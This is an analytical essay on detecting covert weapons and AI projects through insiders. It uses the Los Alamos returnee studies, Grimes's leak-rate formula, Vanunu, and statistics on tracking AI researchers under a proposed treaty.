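In 2017 a Hong Kong newspaper reported that so many Los Alamos scientists had returned to China that people called them the "Los Alamos Club", but it did not name them. A representative of Strider, a company that sells this kind of intelligence, told Federal News Network that the missing names had prompted the firm to investigate. Strider's *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) counts at least 162 people who returned between 1987 and 2021. Fifteen had been permanent staff, 98 postdoctoral researchers and 49 visiting scholars.

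The study's notes cite mostly public web pages, including university profiles, laboratory brochures and Chinese government notices. One is a 2017 advertisement for a research post at Los Alamos. The Chinese version included a request for applicants on a Chinese state scholarship that obliges its holders to return home, but the English version did not mention the scholarship.

Strider's *Los Alamos to the PRC*, a page that markets the company's services, credits "open-source intelligence and advanced analytics" for the result, which is too vague a description for anyone to repeat the search. The figure of 162 is best read as the number of people Strider found, and it averages fewer than five a year. Without knowing how many Chinese scientists worked at Los Alamos and stayed in America, a reader cannot tell whether returning was unusual.

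Strider links the returnees to research on hypersonic flight, warheads that penetrate deep underground, jet engines, unmanned vehicles and quieter submarines. The evidence is most specific for the warheads. Zhao Yusheng, who spent 18 years at Los Alamos and held a high-level security clearance, led a project there in 2004 and 2005 on superhard noses for such weapons. A postdoctoral researcher he had sponsored returned to China in 2006 and filed a defence patent on similar technology the next year. Strider infers that this researcher probably used or copied work from Los Alamos, but does not suggest that anyone in the study broke the law.

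Chen Shiyi, an expert on turbulence, worked at Los Alamos in the 1990s and later directed a Peking University laboratory that, according to Strider, played a key role in developing China's hypersonic glide vehicle. From 2015 to 2020 he was president of the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen, which now employs at least 15 people who had been at Los Alamos, many of whom had personal or professional ties to him. A co-author network could have picked out some of Chen's circle much earlier, since he wrote seven papers in 1998 and 1999 with He Guowei, who went on to model the turbulence that submarines create. But a job at Chen's university is much weaker evidence of weapons work than a patent for a warhead.

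Recruitment from Los Alamos through China's main talent programme peaked between 2013 and 2016, and Strider published its count at least six years later. The study traced who might have helped China develop hypersonic weapons and submarines. The United States already knew that China was developing them, so the delay mattered less than it would have for a hidden project.

### How many recruits went to defence institutions

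China set up the Thousand Talents Program in 2008 to bring leading scientists to the country, most of them Chinese people working abroad. Its youth branch offered researchers under 40 a signing bonus of 500,000 yuan and a post at a Chinese institution. In *The Youth Thousand Talents Plan and China's Military*, Fedasiuk and Feldgoise (2020) found public lists of 3,586 people selected for the youth branch. They counted how many had received offers from 11 institutions that were close to the military or on an American trade restriction list.

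| | Strider | Fedasiuk and Feldgoise |
|---|---|---|
| Who is included | 162 people who returned from Los Alamos, 1987 to 2021 | 3,586 people selected for youth awards, 2011 to 2018 |
| Links to defence | At least 13 outside SUSTech who worked for defence bodies or on research they sponsored | 299 offered posts at the 11 institutions (8.3%) |
| Links to China's nuclear weapons laboratory | At least 7 (about 4%) | 36 offered posts (1%) |

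Only about one youth award in twelve came with an offer from a defence-linked institution. An investigator who treated every award as a sign of military work would have suspected nearly 3,300 people whose offers came from other institutions, mostly leading civilian universities. Fedasiuk and Feldgoise conclude that their finding challenges the common belief that award winners often contribute to China's military.

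The returnees from Los Alamos were about four times as likely to have a link to the nuclear weapons laboratory, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. Strider counted "ties", which can be looser than a job offer. Los Alamos also employs many physicists and materials scientists, whom a weapons laboratory can use, whereas the youth awards often went to biologists.

The 8.3% could be too high or too low. Some people turned their awards down, and others took a post at a defence-linked university without doing any military research. But Peking University is not among the 11 institutions, so a recruit to Chen's hypersonics laboratory would count as a civilian. The lists also show nobody going to the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the military. Fedasiuk and Feldgoise suggest that the published lists may have left such people out for security reasons, in which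 case the figure excludes the recruits of most interest to an intelligence service.

*Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2024) argues that the return of Chinese scientists may matter less than most observers assume. It cites research that found a 30% fall in publications by youth award winners after they returned. An analyst looking for returnees who publish less would therefore find many whose output fell for reasons other than secret work.

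Scientists can also move to China long after they have begun sharing their knowledge there. Gao Huajian, a specialist in the mechanics of materials, took up a professorship in Beijing in January 2024, but he had worked with Chinese institutions for more than twenty years while based in America, Germany and Singapore. Scientists who receive talent-programme awards don't always move. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) explains that China expanded its part-time programmes after officials saw that scholars preferred them to full-time ones.

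### Taking down the lists

Chinese institutions used to advertise their Thousand Talents recruits, but that changed as American security agencies began to scrutinise the programme. Strider dates the first removals of information from Chinese public sources to October 2018. In the South China Morning Post's *As China and US spar over tech, scientists would rather not talk*, one award winner says that around mid-September he was asked to delete every mention of the plan from his homepage. The official website removed the recruits' names, and news articles about the plan disappeared. Science (2022) reports that officials had merged the programme into others and that recruitment continued.

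According to the South China Morning Post's *China mutes volume on Thousand Talents Plan as US spy concerns rise*, officials wanted the deletions to protect scientists who still spent much of their time abroad. A cancer researcher with a second job in America had as much reason to want his name removed as a missile engineer did. The whole list disappeared at once, so its removal didn't indicate whether any particular recruit was doing secret work.

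The removals did little to hide past recruits. Fedasiuk and Feldgoise still found 3,586 names in 2020, some of them in documents on unofficial file-sharing sites. When they looked up 100 of these people, online biographies matched the lists in every case. Later recruits were harder to find, and Strider says its ability to track them declined after 2017. Qiming went further by never publishing its award winners and staying off central government websites, but it still had to tell foreign-based engineers what it was offering, so it could not stay completely hidden. CSET's *Chinese Talent Program Tracker* catalogues many such schemes from Chinese ministry, university and state media websites.

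### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department's China Initiative shows the risk of treating recruitment as evidence of guilt. The department arrested several scientists under the initiative for concealing their part in Chinese talent programmes, and by January 2022 it had charged dozens of people. American officials portrayed Thousand Talents as a way to steal know-how, but many scientists disputed this, according to Science.

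The best-known defendant was Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of tax offences and of lying about his involvement in Thousand Talents and his links to a Chinese university. He was not accused of passing on secrets. Some people connected with the programme did commit serious theft. In May 2022 a judge gave a 14-year prison sentence to a chemical engineer who had applied to the programme and conspired to steal trade secrets for a Chinese company, but neither this case nor Lieber's involved a weapon.

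Estimating how often the initiative suspected the wrong people would require counting the cases that prosecutors dropped or lost and the scientists whom investigators questioned but never charged, as well as the convictions. Only a small share of the youth awards were for defence posts, which suggests that an award alone was a poor reason to suspect anyone of helping China's military.

Suspicion also affected where scientists chose to work. Some who returned to China said that racial hostility and government persecution had made it untenable to stay in the United States, and some cited the enforcement of espionage laws. Hannas and colleagues list these complaints alongside patriotism, better working conditions and offers of senior posts, so it is unclear how many people left mainly out of fear. American investigations helped China recruit any who did. Their departures also made moves to China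 a less reliable sign of weapons work, because more of the people moving had no connection to weapons.

Hannas and colleagues recommend that the US government use public sources to track the movement of scientists, but also that it stop prosecuting marginal infractions and offer the best foreign researchers a faster route to citizenship.

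## How often insiders talk, and how late

Insiders revealed the Chinese prototype chip machine and the size of the Soviet germ weapons programme. A government that relies on insiders needs to know how likely they are to talk and how long it may have to wait.

### Grimes's formula

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) proposed a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes wanted to test claims such as a faked moon landing by asking whether so many people could have stayed quiet.

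chance of exposure by year t = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

N is the number of insiders, and p is the disclosure rate per insider per year. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that nobody talks in a given year, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that somebody does. Grimes treats that chance as the average number of exposures a year and assumes that exposures happen independently and at a steady rate.

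Suppose a project has 500 insiders and runs for five years. If each insider has a 4 in a million chance of talking in a given year, the chance of exposure is 0.2% per year and about 1% over five years. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, those figures rise to 39% and about 86%. (The formula slightly underestimates the five-year figure when insiders are more likely to talk. The chance that all 500 stay quiet for five years is 0.999^2,500, or 8%, so the chance of exposure is 92%.) With 50 insiders, a size that AI might make practical for some projects, the formula's five-year figure falls from 86% to about 22%.

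Grimes estimated p from three American scandals by assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People | Years | p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's (NSA) PRISM internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
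| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest value, to be generous to the conspirators. At that rate, a group of about 2,500 could keep its risk of exposure below 5% for five years, and a group of about 1,250 could do so for ten.

### Problems with the formula and the estimates

Three days after the paper came out, a reader commented on the journal's website that it contained a mistake. Grimes had also modelled groups that shrink as members die or drop out, and his curves showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling. This is impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared it to dead patients coming back to life. The formula had applied the number of insiders left at the end to the whole period.

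Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced it with a version that adds up the risk as the number of insiders, N(s), changes:

chance of exposure by year t = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds)

One of his examples had 5,000 insiders, each with a 5 in a million chance of leaking per year, and a group that halved every ten years. In the original curve, the chance of exposure peaked at 12% after 14 years and then declined, while in the corrected one it keeps climbing towards about 30%. The correction did not change his main results because they assumed a constant number of insiders.

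The estimates of p are a bigger problem. Robbins (2017) objected in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that 30,000 was the NSA's entire workforce, "from director down to janitor". Grimes had chosen the figure to get the lowest possible p. But if only 300 people knew about PRISM, p would be about 400 in a million, a hundred times higher.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, disputes the assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. In 2006, seven years before Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an AT&T technician alleged that the telephone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees also spoke out, but little happened until Snowden supplied proof. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, had tried several times before, and a group of Black professionals had sent two newspapers an editorial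 about it without result.

Grimes's p therefore measures how often an insider talks and convinces the public, so it understates how often insiders talk. An intelligence service may not need public proof, because it can check a tip quietly with satellites or other sources.

### Mordechai Vanunu at Dimona

Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician, supplied proof. He worked from November 1976 to October 1985 at Dimona, Israel's nuclear centre in the Negev desert. His workplace, Machon 2, extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. Israel had hidden the plant from satellites and foreign visitors beneath a little-used building.

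According to the Israeli Supreme Court in *HCJ 5211/04* (2004), Vanunu's politics moved to the far left during Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon. Security agents questioned him about his views, but he kept his job. He later found his name on a list of planned layoffs, which made him more hostile. On two consecutive nights in September 1985, he secretly took about 60 colour photographs inside the plant, including some of a control room and mock-up bomb parts. He left Israel in January 1986 and reached Australia, where a journalist put him in touch with Peter Hounam of the *Sunday Times* of London.

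The newspaper questioned Vanunu for four weeks. It brought in Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at a British nuclear weapons laboratory, to look for scientific flaws in his story. Barnaby found that the flow rates Vanunu gave for liquid in the plant matched the amounts of plutonium he described. Theodore Taylor, who had designed American bombs, studied the photographs and a transcript. The Israeli embassy confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona. Nobody completed a similar routine check on Curveball until after the invasion of Iraq.

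The story appeared on 5 October 1986. By then Israeli agents had kidnapped Vanunu and taken him to Israel. A court there later tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Hounam's *Revealed* (1986) put Israel's arsenal at 100 to 200 weapons, ten times the earlier estimates. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) noted that Vanunu had confirmed much of what experts already suspected. The main surprise was the size of the arsenal.

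Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, rechecked his figures with a computer model of the reactor. They report broad agreement that his information was genuine, but think the newspaper's figure of 40 kilograms of plutonium a year was about twice the true one. Vanunu had described a liquid containing 0.175 grams of plutonium per litre, flowing at 20.9 litres an hour, in a plant that ran day and night for 242 days a year:

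0.175 × 20.9 × 24 × 242 ≈ 21,200 grams, or about 21 kilograms a year

The higher figure came from counting the plutonium "buttons" the plant made each week. Some of these may have contained plutonium recycled from older weapons, which Vanunu would not have known.

By the new estimates, Dimona had made about 390 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1986. That is enough for 78 weapons at 5 kilograms each, or about 98 at the 4 kilograms the *Sunday Times* assumed. The newspaper's lower figure of 100 weapons was therefore slightly more than Israel could have built, and its upper figure of 200 was far too high. But the earlier estimates of perhaps 10 to 20 weapons were much further off.

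Like the Iraqi engineer of 1991, Vanunu was most reliable about equipment he had seen himself. He also said that Israel was enriching uranium with lasers and centrifuges, but he had no access to those areas and could give no details. In 2004 Barnaby declared that Vanunu had a limited grasp of weapons technology (FAS, *Physicists Speak Up for Mordechai Vanunu*, 2004). Barnaby was supporting a petition to lift restrictions on Vanunu after his release, so he had a reason to stress how little Vanunu knew.

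### The spies at Los Alamos

Four people are known to have spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. General Groves's security staff listened to telephone calls and read letters there, but Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015) that they caught no spies.

The public learned of the four Soviet spies at Los Alamos over almost seventy years. Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950, and his courier led the FBI to David Greenglass a few months later. The American government identified the third, physicist Theodore Hall, when it released decoded Soviet cables in 1995. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified the fourth from FBI files.

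The army sent Oscar Seborer, an electrical engineer, to Los Alamos in 1944. After the war he worked for the navy, and officers reported him as a security risk because of his communist connections, but nobody suspected him of spying. He left the United States in July 1951 and later settled in Moscow. The FBI learned of his spying in 1955 through Jack Childs, its informant in the American Communist Party. A lawyer for the party told Childs that Seborer had been "in New Mexico", then wrote on a piece of paper that Seborer had handed over the formula for the bomb. The lawyer then burned the paper. The FBI kept what it had learned secret for decades.

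A historian working out how often people at Los Alamos had talked would therefore have counted no spies in 1949, two in 1950, three in 1995 and four in 2019. In the early 1990s the historian might also have counted "Perseus", a spy who appeared in the memoirs of Soviet intelligence officers. Soviet intelligence had invented Perseus to protect Hall, who was still alive.

### Rates from real projects

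A rough disclosure rate is the number of known disclosures divided by person-years (average staff multiplied by years worked). The staff averages below are assumptions, so the rates are accurate only to within a factor of a few.

- The Soviet germ weapons programme had about 60,000 people at its peak. If the average from 1974 to 1992 was half that, the total is 30,000 × 18 = 540,000 person-years. Two famous defectors, Pasechnik and Alibek, give about 4 disclosures per million person-years.
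- Dimona's staff numbers are secret, but the *Sunday Times* reported that 180 other workers lost their jobs when Vanunu did. With a staff of 1,000 to 3,000 from 1964 to 1986, the total is 22,000 to 66,000 person-years. One whistleblower gives 15 to 45 per million.
- If Los Alamos had an average of 3,000 staff for two years, the total is 6,000 person-years. Four spies give about 670 per million.

Comparing the leak rates of Los Alamos and the Soviet programme is unfair because the Soviet total includes drivers and builders across a whole industry, while Los Alamos was the most secret part of a far larger project. On that comparison, Los Alamos seems to have leaked more than 150 times as fast. Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project up to August 1945, with about 17% leaving each month. That implies an average stay of about six months and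 roughly 240,000 person-years in total. In the Soviet programme, only about 430 people officially knew its purpose at the peak, according to the rough estimate from the Vector institute.

| People counted | Known disclosures | Person-years | Rate per million | Chance that 500 such people expose a project in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons, all staff | 2 | 540,000 | 4 | 1% |
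| Soviet germ weapons, officially cleared staff | 2 | 3,900 | 520 | 68% |
| Dimona, all staff | 1 | 22,000 to 66,000 | 15 to 45 | 4% to 11% |
| Manhattan Project, all staff | 4 | 240,000 | 17 | 4% |
| Los Alamos staff | 4 | 6,000 | 670 | 76% |

The Manhattan Project's rate would be higher if it included spies at other sites. Even so, the rate depends more on who is counted than on which country ran the project. Among people close to the secret, the Soviet and American rates are similar. This supports Grimes's view that conspirators keep secrets mainly by telling few people rather than by finding people who never talk. An analyst who knows only a project's total staff should use the rates for all staff, because the rates for people close to the secret would greatly exaggerate the risk of exposure.

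The remaining differences could be partly due to chance. Two disclosures in 540,000 person-years give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 13 disclosures per million person-years. The interval for the whole Manhattan Project is about 5 to 43, so the two overlap.

### Why some insiders talked

The timing of the Soviet defections is better evidence about causes than the totals. Neither man defected in the programme's first 15 years. Then both defected within about three years, Pasechnik once he could travel and the other after the Soviet state had collapsed. Grimes's formula cannot produce such a change because it keeps p constant. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the corrected version and calls the process "memoryless", meaning that the risk in any year does not depend on what happened earlier. In a real project, p can rise sharply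 when a border opens or a government falls.

Vanunu was able to leave Israel three months after he left his job. The Los Alamos spies did not need to go abroad because the Soviet Union had couriers and sympathisers in the United States. The lawyer who told Childs about Seborer said he had been the go-between for Seborer and a Russian contact. Western intelligence services had no comparable way to approach a scientist in a closed Soviet city. Foreign recruitment can therefore raise the disclosure rate even where staff cannot travel, but recruited spies pass their information to one government, and it may stay secret for decades.

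Beliefs also mattered. Seborer came from a communist family, and Vanunu had turned against his government's policies. But many Soviet biologists believed that the Americans had a similar programme and that their own work was patriotic. Security services look for disloyal beliefs, but they noticed Vanunu's and still failed to stop him.

These influences are hard to separate with so few cases. Los Alamos differed from the Soviet programme in all three respects. A foreign service was recruiting there, its staff lived in a more open country, and some of them admired the Soviet Union.

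People can still reveal a project after they leave it. Vanunu contacted the newspaper after he had resigned, and former staff can remember what they saw for the rest of their lives. Counting only current employees therefore underestimates the person-years and overestimates the rate at which insiders talk, especially in projects with high turnover.

### Secrets that nobody exposed

We know about all these projects because somebody exposed them or a government admitted to them. If there were nine other projects as large and long-lasting as Dimona that no outsider has ever heard of, including them would cut Dimona's rate to a tenth. Nobody can make that correction, because nobody knows how many projects are still secret. Grimes accepted that using exposed secrets might make his p too high, but thought his generous staff numbers more than made up for it. That is plausible for the NSA, where he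 counted all the staff, but it is still a guess.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that older nuclear inspection rules repeatedly missed undeclared sites, and that the strongest modern systems have had no known major failures. That record, too, would leave out any site that was never found. Inspectors also depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites, so inspections could be weaker if few insiders talk.

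Undiscovered spies bias the estimates in the opposite direction. The number of known spies at Los Alamos doubled between 1950 and 2019 as more were discovered. Western agencies may also have had sources inside the Soviet programme whom they have never named. The numbers of known disclosures and known projects are both minimums, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the one in the table.

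### Years to suspicion and years to confirmation

Foreign governments usually suspected a project long before an insider confirmed it.

| Project | Counted from | First serious suspicion abroad | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb, as seen from Moscow | Decision to expand the work, late 1941 | 1942, under 1 year | Spies at Los Alamos by 1945, under 4 years |
| Israeli nuclear weapons | Reactor start, about 1964 | 1960, about 4 years before the start | Vanunu in 1986, about 22 years |
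| Soviet germ weapons | Approval of the expansion, end of 1971 | 1980, about 8 years | Pasechnik in 1989, about 18 years, and Yeltsin's admission in 1992, about 20 |

People outside the projects raised the early suspicions. Flyorov noticed that papers were missing, and American analysts re-examined their satellite pictures after émigrés reported an anthrax outbreak. In December 1960 American intelligence concluded that Israel was secretly building a reactor at Dimona, and American inspectors spent a day there in May 1961. The director told them that the reactor had three cooling loops of 13 megawatts each, so it could run at about 40 megawatts instead of the official 26. In 1982 the French writer Pierre Péan published a book describing France's help with the reactor and a plant to extract plutonium.

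Confirmation took much longer, partly because even the insiders who eventually talked had kept quiet for years. Vanunu worked at Dimona for almost nine years before he took his photographs. By the time he published them in 1986, Israel had been making plutonium for about two decades. Nobody has since given the public a comparable account. Thirty-five years later, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin had no new information about how the reactor had operated since 1986, except satellite images showing that it was still running.

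## Could following AI researchers reveal a covert AI project?

No international agreement limits the development of advanced AI, but researchers have drafted proposals for one. A government that signed such an agreement might continue development in secret. Other governments would look first for its computers, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make.

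Research into better training methods can need far less hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let anyone keep up to 16 of them, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. A secret group could therefore do a good deal of research on hardware that inspectors had no reason to visit. The group would eventually need more chips, because ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones. Until then, the people working for it might be the best evidence that it existed.

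### How many people there are to watch

Estimates of the number of relevant experts differ widely, mainly because they cover different people. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) put it at hundreds to thousands, including specialists in chip design and manufacturing. Writing alone in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher cites a range from thousands to tens of millions and calls tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. The range comes from the draft treaty that Scher wrote with three colleagues in 2025.

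| Who is counted | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People critical to developing the most capable models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI chip and chip equipment companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

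To estimate the technical staff, Scher and his colleagues added up the contributors named in announcements and papers for six models from American and Chinese companies. They got 2,708, then raised the total to about 5,000 to account for other companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that had not given enough detail to count. Their figure for critical people is weaker because it relies partly on one employer's opinion. David Luan, who led an Amazon research laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". A government that could not hire any of those 150 might accept less experienced people.

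Contributor lists also give an idea of how many people a secret project would need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 85 of them "core", and 1,254 contributors to Google's Gemini, 712 of them core. The companies define these terms differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who helped, such as those who built the data centres. Still, they suggest a project relying on human researchers would need hundreds of them.

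An analyst who followed only the few hundred best-known AI researchers could check each one carefully, but a government could avoid the people on that list by training new graduates, as China did in its secret chip-machine project. Following tens of thousands of researchers would catch more of the recruits, but it would also flag far more people who had changed jobs for ordinary reasons.

### Silence in a field that already keeps secrets

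Flyorov could infer a secret weapons project from missing fission papers because physicists normally published such work. Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a researcher who joins one may publish much less.

Suppose that 90% of researchers who join a secret project stop publishing, but so do 60% of those who stay outside it. A halt in publishing then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with 8 in the earlier example of research institutes. If 300 of 20,000 researchers work on the project, the chance that any given researcher works on it is 1.5%. Learning that the researcher has stopped publishing raises that chance to only about 2.2%.

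A ban on AI research would make silence even less useful as a sign of a secret project. Researchers who obeyed the ban would stop publishing on the forbidden subjects, as members of a secret project would. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI (the most capable systems) would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level once such research became a crime. Thousands of people might then stop publishing and look for other work in the same year, which would be an ideal time for a government to recruit some of them.

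Under a ban, new papers would be more revealing than missing ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests watching for people who keep publishing forbidden results or organising events, perhaps because they oppose the rules on principle. This could catch people who break the rules openly, but a government hiding a project would not let its staff publish.

The contributor lists that companies release with their models are another public record. An analyst could use software like that used to search nuclear papers to check whether someone named on one model is missing from the next. But even the number of names is uncertain, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 529 contributors to Llama 3 and the draft treaty counts 559 authors. A missing name could mean that the person moved to a secret laboratory, or only that the company changed its rules for giving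 credit.

### A hidden 300 among 20,000

Job changes are easier to see than silence, but AI researchers often move for ordinary reasons. Suppose an analyst follows 20,000 researchers, and in an average year 10% of them, or 2,000 people, stop publishing and outsiders can no longer tell where they work. If a secret project takes another 300, the total rises to 2,300.

If each researcher has a fixed 10% chance of leaving, independently of the others, the yearly total has a standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies) of:

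√(20,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 42 people

The extra 300 are then about seven standard deviations above the average, far too many to be chance.

In practice the 10% rate would vary from year to year. Investors might fund a wave of new companies one year, and a secretive company might hire hundreds of people the next. If the rate has a standard deviation of two percentage points, that alone would move the total by about 400 people in a typical year. The extra 300 departures would then be only about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and more than one in five years without a project would have a total at least that high. A total of 2,300 or more would be only about twice as likely with a project as without one. A project would have to take about 800 people to raise the total by two standard deviations.

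A shorter list can help if the project needs a larger share of the people on it. The table also includes a list of 500 leading researchers, 30 of whom join the project.

| People followed | Usual departures | Taken by the project | Standard deviations if the rate is fixed | Standard deviations if the rate varies by two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 50 | 30 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

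The shorter list works better here because the project takes 6% of the people on it, compared with 1.5% of those on the longer one. If the project avoided famous people, the shorter list would lose this advantage. The analyst would also need many years of records to learn how much the rate usually varies, and AI companies have grown so quickly that old records may be a poor guide.

### Why groups reveal more than totals

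An analyst can learn more by checking whether the people who left used to work together. Suppose the analyst uses co-authorship to divide the 20,000 researchers into 2,000 groups of ten. If each researcher has an independent 10% chance of leaving each year, the chance that at least six members of a given group leave in the same year is about 1 in 6,800. Among 2,000 groups, this would happen about once every three years. Even if the departure rate rose to 12%, the analyst would expect fewer than one such group a year.

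Suppose the project recruits 300 people, six from each of five research groups and the other 270 from across the field. The total number of departures might look ordinary, but five groups would have broken up in one year, which is very hard to explain by chance.

A group could also leave together because a start-up or rival company hired the whole team. If such companies hire away 20 groups a year, the project accounts for only 5 of the 25. That proportion is not much higher than 300 out of 2,300 departures, but an investigator can look into 25 groups one at a time. Many start-ups will also become known when they raise money or release a product. If 15 of the 20 innocent groups turn up at known companies, ten groups remain, and half of them belong to the project.

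Large AI papers make such groups harder to find. Treating all 1,254 Gemini contributors as co-authors would produce almost 786,000 pairs, many of whom have probably never worked together. Papers with few authors would be a better guide to real teams.

A government could avoid leaving this pattern by recruiting people who did not know one another, but it would then have to build teams from strangers. It could also give the secret work to researchers at an existing AI company. Tracking job changes would not reveal the project, because the researchers would keep the same employer. Their colleagues might notice, so inspectors have a reason to interview staff as well as track where they work.

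### China's limits on travel

It has become harder to follow China's AI researchers through their travel abroad. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). Business Today (2026) added that officials were choosing people, including company founders and senior researchers, by their importance to national technology priorities rather than by job title alone.

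In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval to travel too, even for short trips, according to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). China had not banned all these people from travelling, and it was unclear whether the rule applied to every restricted employee's family. Similar limits had long covered managers of state companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some top academics.

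New national rules that took effect on 15 September also let officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules and might endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials could define such offences vaguely, and that outsiders would learn how they used the power only from actual cases.

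These limits are weak evidence of a covert project because China has an obvious commercial reason to restrict its best engineers even without one. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site summarising Bloomberg's September report, describes growing official concern about losing talent and technology after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. The Chinese government later made Meta undo the purchase.

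A foreign analyst would learn more from the names of the restricted people than from the existence of the policy. If officials restricted an engineer with no known job in AI or chips, the analyst might want to find out what that engineer was doing. But the government has not published a list, and the reports mention companies that were already known to be important.

The travel limits do weaken other evidence. A Chinese researcher's absence from a foreign conference is now weaker evidence about that person's work, because many colleagues with ordinary jobs may also be unable to go. The limits could also prevent disclosures. Vladimir Pasechnik could not defect until Soviet officials let him travel, and Shahram Amiri reportedly went back to Iran because he missed his family. A researcher who can travel only without a spouse and children has a strong reason to go home and keep quiet. According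 to InternetUA, Bloomberg thought the policy might push ambitious specialists to decide early in their careers whether to leave China. Specialists who left that early would probably have no secrets to reveal.

### Plans to protect and question insiders

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban and rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the most promising for finding covert projects. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted a treaty to halt work towards AI much more capable than humans. He therefore has an interest in showing that governments could enforce a ban, but he is unsure how easy enforcement would be.

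*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, written mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, is more cautious and calls the reliability of whistleblower programmes and interviews unclear, because a government could staff a project with a few loyal people and watch them closely. Both methods are nonetheless cheap and familiar, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that they could be ready in less than a year, whereas many technical checks on AI chips need years of development. Insiders could also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, since somebody would have to tamper with the chips or alter their design.

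Historical disclosure rates give a rough estimate of the chance of exposure. In Grimes's model, a 300-person project would have a 51% chance of exposure within five years at the rate for officially cleared staff in the Soviet germ weapons programme, and a 60% chance at the Los Alamos rate. Those rates seem more suitable than the much lower ones for all staff, because most people on a small research project would know what they were building. If the project needed only two years, the chances would fall to 25% and 31%. They might be higher with good whistleblower protection or lower with strict security.

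The draft treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview people who had worked on forbidden subjects or were working on related ones, monitor where these people were employed, and place auditors in some organisations. As a precedent, it cites the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Employment monitoring could address the turnover problem, because officials could ask for an explanation from each person who left public view. In the example above, that would mean about 2,300 enquiries a year, but a government running a secret project could supply false answers for its 300 recruits.

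Employees need a safe way to talk to inspectors. Encrypted messages are not enough if their employer has tampered with their computers or is filming them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes that companies regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit would not identify a whistleblower.

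During the visit, an employee could read some of the company's official declarations about the employee's own work and tell the inspectors if anything was wrong. Both sides would supervise the computer without seeing its screen. The employee could expose a violation even without knowing about the secret project. An engineer might notice, for example, that the declared use of some computers did not match what the team had been doing.

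A company might send the wrong people to meet inspectors. The inspectors could check the visitors against publication records and social media, ask them about their supposed jobs, and see whether the number of staff looked normal. Public papers would show whom the inspectors ought to meet, even if they could not reveal the secret project. Sending everyone would be impractical for the largest suppliers, such as the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, which each have around 100,000 employees.

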